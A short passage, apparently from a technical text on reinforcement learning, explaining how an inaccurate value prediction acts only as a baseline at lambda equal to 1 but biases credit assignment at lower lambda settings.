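although the true chance is 0.5. At $\lambda = 1$, with a loss that sums over turns, this error only adds noise because the prediction serves as a baseline. At lower settings, the prediction partly replaces the outcome, so an action that leads to this state can get credit for a success chance that it doesn't have.
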